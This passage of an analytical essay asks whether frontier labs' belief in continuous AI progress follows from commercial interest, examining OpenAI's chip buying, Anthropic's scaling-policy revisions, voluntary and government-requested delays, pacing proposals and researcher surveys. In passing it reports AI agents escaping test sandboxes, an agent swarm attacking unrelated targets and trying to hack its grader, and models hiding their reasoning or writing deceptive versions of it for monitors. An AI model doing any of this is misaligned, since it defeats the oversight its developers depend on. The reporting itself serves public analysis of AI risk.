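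Another commenter answered that this was the wrong comparison. OpenAI and its rivals would exist with or without Altman's factories, so the comparison should be between the world's stock of chips with the factories and without them, and the factories would obviously increase it. Bringing AGI closer also doesn't always slow the takeoff. If a century of technical progress happened overnight, AGI might arrive the next day and the takeoff would be extremely fast. Hurrying slows the takeoff only if some bottleneck remains, and for people who reason as Altman did in 2023, the main bottleneck is chips. One defender of the plan then admitted to having perhaps got "carried away".

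The answer seems to me only partly right on the argument's own terms. A chip in constant use is not idle, but a lab can switch it to other work. A lab that trains models on a tenth of its chips and serves customers with the rest could train on ten times as many as soon as a breakthrough made it worthwhile. If gw is right about OpenAI's stalled pretraining, OpenAI may have built up the kind of overhang that Altman had warned about.

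Lovely later commented that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in deals for computing power in 2025, about a fifth of the sum reported the year before. By then OpenAI was defending its approach on the grounds that progress was continuous, whereas in 2023 it had argued that it needed to hurry to keep progress smooth. OpenAI kept scaling even though its stated reason had changed, as the commercial explanation predicts.

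A more charitable reading is that OpenAI became more confident that progress is continuous and so worried less about overhangs. The 2023 statement already described the first AGI as a point on a continuum, so OpenAI did not invent that view later to justify buying chips. But OpenAI has not explained what made it more confident, and in 2023 it expected the final stages of the transition to go "pretty quickly" even after a slow start.

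This episode supports the charge that OpenAI's belief in continuous progress makes little difference to how much it scales. The company was already scaling when Altman wrote that takeoff "could be slow or fast", and it scaled further after settling on continuous progress. The episode can't show that OpenAI holds the belief because it is convenient, as an honest believer might have bought the same chips. It also doesn't suggest that OpenAI secretly expects large jumps, since a company that did would have more reason to fear a huge stock of chips.

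### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would have to pause.

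Anthropic's policy made exceptions for competition well before the company dropped the promise. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research group GovAI, that the first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

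The policy also relied on the continuity premise, because it used the kind of margin between tests that Bowman describes. It required Anthropic to retest its models after every fourfold increase in effective computation and to include a sixfold buffer in its tests. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities currently improve "more smoothly with scale". The new policy replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates and let six months of post-training improvements accumulate between full assessments, up from three.

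Here Anthropic used the premise to excuse a missed safety requirement, as critics suspect labs of doing. But it reported the lapse itself and warned that it might need numerical predictions in future. It also reasonably defended the longer interval by arguing that three months left its staff too little time to test thoroughly.

### The 2026 revision

Anthropic removed the promise to pause in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but some stronger measures, including security that could stop hostile states from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry.

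Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan was blunter in a *TIME* interview quoted by Futurism, saying the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

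The remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix on competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
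| All competitors at the frontier can make such an argument | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix contains no commitment to delay when a careless competitor is ahead or close behind, which is when a pause would be most expensive. Anthropic would also find it hard to show a clear lead, since Claude Fable 5.2 is only three points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Anthropic's own capability index. Williams and Freund describe the revision as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if others did not keep up. It now promises weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do or if it is clearly ahead.

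The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still contains the lone-pause argument. Since April, the appendix has also said that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, an addition described as a clarification. The July version also narrows the definition of dramatic acceleration. Steady progress does not qualify, even if it would be much slower without AI tools. A doubled rate of progress can qualify if automation plausibly caused much of the increase and further acceleration looks likely. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled comes close to meeting this definition, so whether the commitments apply could soon depend on the wording.

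### Blurred thresholds

Anthropic gave reasons for the revision besides competition. It wrote in the announcement that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It had also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

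Gradual progress, which the labs expect to give them warning, can also carry models through a dangerous range without giving anyone a clear moment to stop, whereas a sudden jump past a threshold would be obvious.

Williams and Freund report a further justification that is more relevant to commercial pressure. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. That is close to an admission that money could distort a lab's judgement of what its models can do. However, the incentive does not prove distortion, and in May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards although it was unsure whether they were necessary. The incentive also concerns how capable the present model is, and a lab could misjudge that while correctly predicting whether the next model will jump ahead.

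### Competition and belief

Some critics felt that Anthropic had broken its word. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment, and argued that nobody has committed to anything if they can rewrite the commitment whenever they like. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, replied that he had always expected large changes and had seen few specifics about who promised what. Another commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned the leaders' financial stake in the company. A reviewer in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* had earlier called the policy misleading and did not expect Anthropic to pause in practice.

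Anthropic's conduct suggests that its 2023 promise to pause did not bind it. When the company foresaw capability levels at which keeping the promise might mean stopping, it changed the promise. Doing so in advance was more honest than quietly breaking it later, but it also meant that the promise never led Anthropic to pause.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic named the competitive pressure it was under, so its revision is strong evidence that competition changes a lab's policy. Competitive pressure can exist without a desire for revenue, since a lab that cared only about influencing how others build AI would also fear falling behind. Outsiders can hardly tell the two motives apart, because both lead a lab to train the next model.

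The revision is much weaker evidence on whether competition changes what Anthropic believes about continuity. Anthropic did not claim in its public explanation that jumps had become less likely, and nothing suggests that it privately expects them. The missing buffer modestly supports the idea that Anthropic accepts continuity more readily when doubting it would be expensive. The revision better supports the charge that Anthropic would behave the same way without assuming continuity. If stopping alone helps nobody, as Kaplan says, evidence of a coming jump would not be enough to make Anthropic stop while its competitors carried on.

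Anthropic's chief executive leaves more room for stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". In late November, Anthropic also delayed its next model by six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), although its competitors were close behind. A clear lead with a highly capable model would be a better test. If competition is what keeps Anthropic from pausing, it should then slow down until it can show that the risk is contained.

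## Conduct that costs the labs speed or revenue

Labs that cared only about growth would sell each model as soon as customers would pay for it and train the next one as fast as they could. In 2026 the labs sometimes held back, and those decisions count against a purely commercial explanation if the labs made them freely and gave up something valuable.

### Delays the labs chose

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, but did not release it to the public (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO*). The restriction probably cost Anthropic revenue, but outsiders can't tell how much. Anthropic gave up sales to the public but could still earn money from the partners, and a public release might have made it responsible for a wave of break-ins. A lab short of computing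 power might also prefer a few large customers.

The delay Anthropic announced in November is a clearer case. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

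That is plausible as a statement about competition. Epoch measured the frontier advancing 14 points a year, or about 1.6 points in six weeks. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by three points on Anthropic's own index, so if the two scales are similar, the six-week delay could erase about half the lead.

The delay does much less to postpone dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that it pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, and thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continued during the six weeks. A delay can therefore hurt a lab's business while adding little safety, but only the harm to the business matters for the commercial explanation.

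As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this policy throughout the takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait directly slows Anthropic at a time when automated research seems to be driving much of its progress, though Anthropic can end the experiment whenever it likes.

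OpenAI has also paused training twice, the second time in September after its agents again escaped a secure test environment, as *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure 'sandbox' again* (2026). A pause after an escape is weaker evidence than one taken in advance, because continuing might have cost the company more. It is hard to see any sacrifice in the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which came only two days after OpenAI announced the model's Critical rating. Work on safeguards may have delayed the launch before that announcement, but customers would not have noticed the delay.

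### Delays the government asked for

In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". According to Riley, he also said this was the fastest path to a broad release, which he hoped would follow a couple of weeks later.

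The result looked much like Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview, but it is not evidence that OpenAI will give up revenue for safety, because Altman said that cooperating was the quickest way to reach the rest of his customers.

Anthropic limited its sales voluntarily in April, but in June the administration forced it to take Mythos and a companion model offline under an emergency export-control directive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes is left with no choice by circumstances that are not obvious. This makes voluntary sacrifices hard to count. After June, every lab had reason to fear government intervention if it released a dangerous model or secured one poorly, and a lab that expects an order may prefer to act first.

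### Models that may never be released

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies had struggled in internal tests to contain or control unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive version of it for human monitors. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release such models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all.

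OpenAI and Anthropic both replied without promising to withhold anything. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it may "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

A lab also gives up less than it might seem by withholding full public access to a model, because it can still use the model to speed up its own research or build it into products for particular fields. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, came from an unreleased version of Claude and was probably better publicity than most product launches. Withholding models does weaken OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, because society cannot adapt to models it never encounters.

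Employees with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These employees are close to the decisions, but they were predicting a choice the executives had not yet made. Their fears also complicate the idea that labs come to hold convenient beliefs because everyone who worries leaves, since many worried people evidently still work there.

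Mills's sources said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies. Researchers who secretly expected large jumps would have been less shocked, so this counts against the accusation that the labs do not believe their own premise. One of the DeepMind paper's authors suggested that progress which looks abrupt to the public looks continuous to developers, and the researchers' shock counts against that too.

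### What Amodei and Pachocki propose

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to *Fortune* (2026), the statement asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Amodei and Pachocki signed it. On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the time to slow down had come.

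Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that in six to twelve months, a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

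Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

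Pachocki's proposal, from November, could turn out to be stricter. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes its central passage. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to test powerful models and challenge their safety cases before anyone uses them. He also wants developers to commit to stopping at a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

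| Proposal | Who would have to act | What they would do | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei, September) | Every frontier lab; Anthropic has already committed | Give outside evaluators access much like an employee's | What happens if the evaluators object |
| Democratic coordination (Amodei, September) | Frontier labs in democratic countries, with government support | Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | How labs can agree without breaking antitrust law |
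| Global coordination (Amodei, September) | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Coordinate as far as possible | How to verify compliance |
| Waiting period (Amodei, November) | Frontier labs, under a new law | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors | How much more capable a model must be |
| Common limits (Pachocki, November) | All frontier developers | Stop at an agreed level until monitoring improves | Where the first limit lies and who enforces it |

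Stanciuc points out that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. But Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI already had a model at 0.732 in November. If OpenAI's scores keep falling at their 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, the company will reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model and 0.68 after about four months. A limit near the top of that range would stop OpenAI early in 2027, quite possibly before its rivals had finished negotiating.

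Amodei's plan for coordination among labs faces a legal obstacle because competitors who agree to restrain their products may violate antitrust law. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the labs' discussions or "at least" enabled them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The government would not need to take part, but it would need to grant an antitrust waiver. Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do.

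### Who would gain from a joint slowdown

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of themselves and other subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that the agreement makes their subscriptions less valuable. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

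According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to a private agreement among the companies to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Endorsing an essay falls short of making such an agreement, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November.

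Still, labs could profit from slowing down together. Suppose two labs split a market worth $20 billion a year, and training a new model costs $6 billion. If only one lab trains a new model, it takes $8 billion in sales from the other. Each lab earns $10 billion if neither trains one, but only $4 billion after training costs if both do. Yet whatever its rival does, a lab is $2 billion better off if it trains, so both of them do.

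Labs say they need coordination to escape this kind of trap. In the example, an agreement would be worth $6 billion a year to each lab, whether or not it made anyone safer. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

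In the example, a new model only moves customers from one lab to another. If new models instead mainly bring in new spending, as the labs' rapid growth suggests, slowing down would reduce the labs' sales. Anthropic would also still have to pay for the computing power it has ordered. A joint slowdown might therefore raise or lower profits, so a lab's support for one is weak evidence about its motives.

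Which companies gain also depends on the kind of limit. If every lab must progress at the same slower rate, as Amodei's plan for coordination might require, the leader keeps its lead. A limit on how capable models may become, like Pachocki's, stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. OpenAI is roughly tied with Anthropic for the lead, so it is proposing a rule that would stop it before most of its competitors. That is hard to explain as an attempt to protect its position, unless complying with the rule is so expensive that smaller developers give up.

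The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of something like this. It compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process so costly that cheaper generic drugs never reach the market. The generic drugs stand for open-source models, and the approval process stands for the independent safety testing that Amodei wants the government to enforce. Amodei rejected similar accusations in August, saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (*Fortune*, 2026). His defence depends on whether the rules exempt developers well behind the frontier, which would leave Anthropic bearing most of the cost.

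The choice of metric could favor one company. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so if a passage contains 90 units of surprise for two equally good models, the one that splits it into 100 tokens scores 0.9 and the one that splits it into 150 scores 0.6. A simple limit per token would therefore stop Anthropic long before OpenAI. Developers could fix this by measuring surprise per character, and Pachocki wants to use other measurements as well. Anthropic's published objections to the metric are about different problems, but the company also had a competitive reason to raise them.

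### Whether the calls are cheap

Warning that a model might take over the internet can also be good advertising, because it implies that the model is powerful. In June Amodei called for the government to be able to block dangerous AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that he was using such scenarios as a marketing ploy. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic was also boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Anthropic's shares began trading in November, less than two weeks before Amodei's second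 essay on pacing.

A lab risks especially little speed or revenue by calling for others to act if it expects them to refuse. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel implies in the title of *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026) that Amodei's plan was meant to fail. There was little prospect of a law in September. Congress had largely stalled on AI, and President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

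Critics of the July statement had already objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the labs could stop themselves, as the newsletter The AI Daily Brief noted. Anthropic answers that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. Downes (2026) relays this quotation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and doubts that Amodei's measures would address the risk. Anthropic's answer has some merit, but it resembles the one the company gave when it dropped its promise to pause, and a company that never meant to stop could give it too.

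Making some of these calls now carries more risk for the labs. In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous internal training as well as releases. Such a law may now pass, because Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. His September essay had already helped to get Anthropic sued. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, the one step in the September plan that it could take alone. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, which evaluators invited by a company cannot do.

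OpenAI gave competitors useful information when it published Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki wrote that the log-perplexity scores give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Mowshowitz, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thanked OpenAI for sharing the scores "at a real cost to itself". The scores may also have benefited OpenAI by showing potential investors how quickly its models were improving, and Riley had reported in June that the company was considering a stock-market listing in 2027.

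### The premise as a reason to slow down

Amodei's argument for slowing down relies on the continuity premise. An extra year with today's models is worth having only if lessons from them apply to the more powerful models that follow. If a sharp left turn were coming, the extra year would mainly delay it. Amodei's warning about the internet also relies on the premise, because he imagines the misbehaviour of one swarm repeated with somewhat greater abilities.

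Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already cited steady progress as a reason for new policy. It compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Even predictable growth is worrying if institutions respond to it that slowly.

Pachocki also extrapolates from recent progress to find the range where he expects transformative capabilities. A lab can measure log-perplexity throughout a training run and stop when the model reaches the limit, even if the finished model would have gone far beyond it. But the limit protects people only if nothing too dangerous appears before the model reaches it. Pachocki admits that he does not know what the next capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. He relies on log-perplexity improving smoothly while expecting surprises in what models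 can do, much as Anthropic did in 2023.

Both men have therefore kept the premise while losing confidence that safety work will keep pace. In 2025 OpenAI concluded from the premise of continuous progress that releasing models helps safety, and in 2026 its chief scientist used a smooth measure of progress to propose a point at which developers should stop. This is a problem for the commercial explanation. If the labs held the premise only because it permits scaling, their leaders would have had no reason to use it to argue for slowing down.

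The premise of continuous progress still leaves the labs plenty of room to do business. Amodei continues to call a pause undesirable, partly because he believes developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take that position, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to set a good example. A lab can deal with continuous but overly fast progress by spending longer on each model before training the next, but if Amodei expected a large jump, the same concern for safety would be a reason to stop training before it happened.

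## Whether people without a commercial stake agree

If commercial interest produced the assumption of continuous progress, people who profit from AI should hold it more often than people who do not. Testing this requires comparing lab researchers with equally well-informed outsiders. Suppose nine in ten lab researchers expect continuity. If nine in ten outsiders do too, there is no gap for commercial interest to explain, but if only four in ten do, commercial interest is one possible explanation for the gap.

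Lab researchers' views could also differ from those of people without a commercial stake because lab researchers see unreleased models, spend their days with like-minded colleagues, and chose to work at a lab. A gap between the two groups would therefore be fairly weak evidence that money shaped lab researchers' beliefs, while the absence of a gap would be stronger evidence that it did not.

### Outsiders who expect continuity

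Paul Christiano, whom Google DeepMind cites in arguing against a sudden jump, predicted in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He was not fully independent, because he worked at OpenAI when he wrote the essay. But OpenAI was then a nonprofit that had no shares to give its staff and would not sell a product for another two years, so his stake was much smaller than that of an OpenAI researcher today.

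Christiano left his job at an AI lab in 2021 to start a research nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Late that year he was still defending continuity in long debates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which left them little closer to agreement. If the lab job had produced Christiano's view, it would be hard to explain why he kept it after leaving. AI Impacts, which found large jumps uncommon, doesn't sell AI either. But Christiano helped Katja Grace set it up, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people with no connection.

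Outsiders who accept continuity are not necessarily reassured by it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project. In the project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI begins the year carrying out research tasks under human direction and ends up improving itself faster than people can follow. It passes through intermediate stages, so the scenario is compatible with continuity relative to inputs. Yet the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so its views would be of little help to a company seeking permission to scale.

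### Doubts inside the labs

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to end in catastrophe. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of that team anonymously rated each reason and added comments, giving their own opinions rather than the company's.

One item on the list is that fast capability gains are likely and may break many safety assumptions at once. The team counted it among the most controversial items. One person agreed, expecting AI development to "get very crazy very fast" once systems reached roughly human level. Two mostly agreed, though one added that fast gains need not be discontinuous. A fourth doubted that fast gains were likely but accepted that they would break safety assumptions if they happened.

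The team also disagreed about whether many alignment problems will stay hidden until AI is dangerous. One commenter mostly agreed that they will, another mostly disagreed, expecting demonstrations of the problems beforehand, and a third was unsure because researchers can look for examples in weaker systems. Two people agreed or mostly agreed that once capabilities start to generalise far, they generalise further than alignment, which is close to Soares's idea of a sharp left turn. But someone else rejected a related claim because it relied on a sharp left turn, "which doesn't seem that likely to me".

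In a 2022 exercise, some of DeepMind's own safety researchers listed "Will capabilities increase smoothly?" as an unresolved question, three years before Shah and colleagues built a safety plan on the assumption that they will. The person who ran the exercise later thought that opinions were probably still as divided, but had not repeated it. Evidently, people can work for a lab and still doubt that progress will be continuous. However, alignment researchers are unusual employees because their work matters more if AI is dangerous, and eight of them cannot represent a whole company.

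*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a more recent and more limited doubt about continuity, from a research scientist at a frontier lab. The scientist expects a "bootstrapping level", a threshold beyond which AI can judge its own answers and progress without waiting for people. For planning, though, the scientist assumes continuous progress, with the length of task AI can complete still doubling about every four months.

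| | Expects progress without large jumps | Doubts it, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Works at a frontier lab | Christiano (OpenAI, 2018); Shah and colleagues (Google DeepMind, 2025); Amodei (Anthropic, 2026) | Some of eight alignment staff (Google DeepMind, 2022); an anonymous research scientist (frontier lab, 2025) |
| Works elsewhere | Grace (AI Impacts, 2020); Christiano (Alignment Research Center, 2021); Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project, 2025) | Soares and Yudkowsky (MIRI, 2022); Mowshowitz (independent writer, 2025) |

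People can evidently come to expect continuity without a commercial stake, and doubt it despite having one. The table doesn't show how common each combination is, because it lists people who happened to give an opinion on a disputed question. Its rows also aren't fully separate, since Christiano appears in both and Kokotajlo formed some of his views at OpenAI. Labs also give outside researchers grants, computing power and early access to models, so even people who have never worked at a lab may have something to lose by annoying one.

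### Interviews sorted by employer

Field and colleagues come closest to measuring how belief varies with employer. They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. One question was whether there was a clear, continuous path to AI that automates AI research.

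Most of the lab researchers expected continuous progress and thought incremental improvements would be enough. The academics were more divided, and several thought the field would need conceptual breakthroughs. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance, but a professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. People who had left the labs had mixed views.

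The commercial explanation predicts this pattern, in which belief is strongest among people with a stake and weaker among those who have given theirs up. But the question was whether known methods will lead to automated research, not whether capabilities will jump relative to inputs. A researcher who thinks a breakthrough is necessary might expect a long delay, a sudden jump, or both.

The lab researchers also took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did. If the lab researchers had wanted their work to seem safe, the academics' scepticism would have suited them better. Their views are easier to explain as hype, since investors would like to hear that there is a clear path to automated research. Some of the more sceptical interviewees said that labs have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors, not peer reviewers.

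The interviewees offered other explanations too. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had seen earlier objections to rapid progress turn out to be false. Others said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for labs.

Universities are not a neutral comparison either. One PhD student said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher thought academics feared losing funding. An academic's account of an AI safety event in October 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), traces this caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised too much. Researchers who trained in that culture learned to value rigorous results over predictions. Training can spread a belief this way without anyone paying for it, and presumably does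 so in Silicon Valley too. What people have read may also matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many experts highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety.

With so few interviews, a difference between the groups could well be due to chance. Suppose six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path. Even if employer made no difference, distributing those ten people at random among the 16 would put at least six in the lab group about 12% of the time. The four former employees are even weaker evidence, since one change of mind would shift their share by 25 percentage points. The sample was also not random, as ten of the interviewees came through personal contacts and recommendations. Field and colleagues used Claude, a product of one of the labs, to sort the answers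 into categories.

### Larger surveys

AI Impacts has run much bigger surveys. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports the results. AI Impacts asked respondents how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be "broadly correct". According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and within five years this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster.

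The survey also asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. About 300 people answered each of these questions in 2023.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress two years later | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress 30 years later | 80% | 80% |
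| AI vastly better than humans two years later | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans 30 years later | 50% | 60% |

In 2016 none of the three labs sold a chatbot, and by late 2023 AI was a booming industry. If commercial excitement strongly affected what researchers believe about an intelligence explosion, these answers should have changed, but they hardly did. However, the figures combine university and company researchers, so a change in the smaller group might not show.

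They also concern speed in calendar time, which the continuity premise leaves open. Another survey question asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought all five had mattered substantially, cheaper computing the most and researcher effort and better algorithms the least. That fits DeepMind's picture of progress as the sum of many contributions, but so many people answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question.

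Researchers' views differ by employer when money is directly involved. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), people who worked in the AI industry were more willing than others to let AI companies train their models on public data. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to favour developing AI quickly. Their forecast may have shaped their preference, or the other way round, and a single survey can't show which. Asking a few hundred people in industry and a few hundred academics about jumps in AI progress relative to inputs would test the commercial explanation far better than the evidence above.

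Concern about the speed of AI progress, at least, now extends well beyond people who have nothing to gain from AI. In 2023, about 35% of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a different survey, in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned of "a real risk" that capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote of being surprised every few months by how fast AI advances, despite repeatedly updating predictions. Repeated surprise in the same direction may mean that progress comes in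 jumps, but it may also result from making linear forecasts of progress that is smooth and accelerating.

### The critics' own stakes

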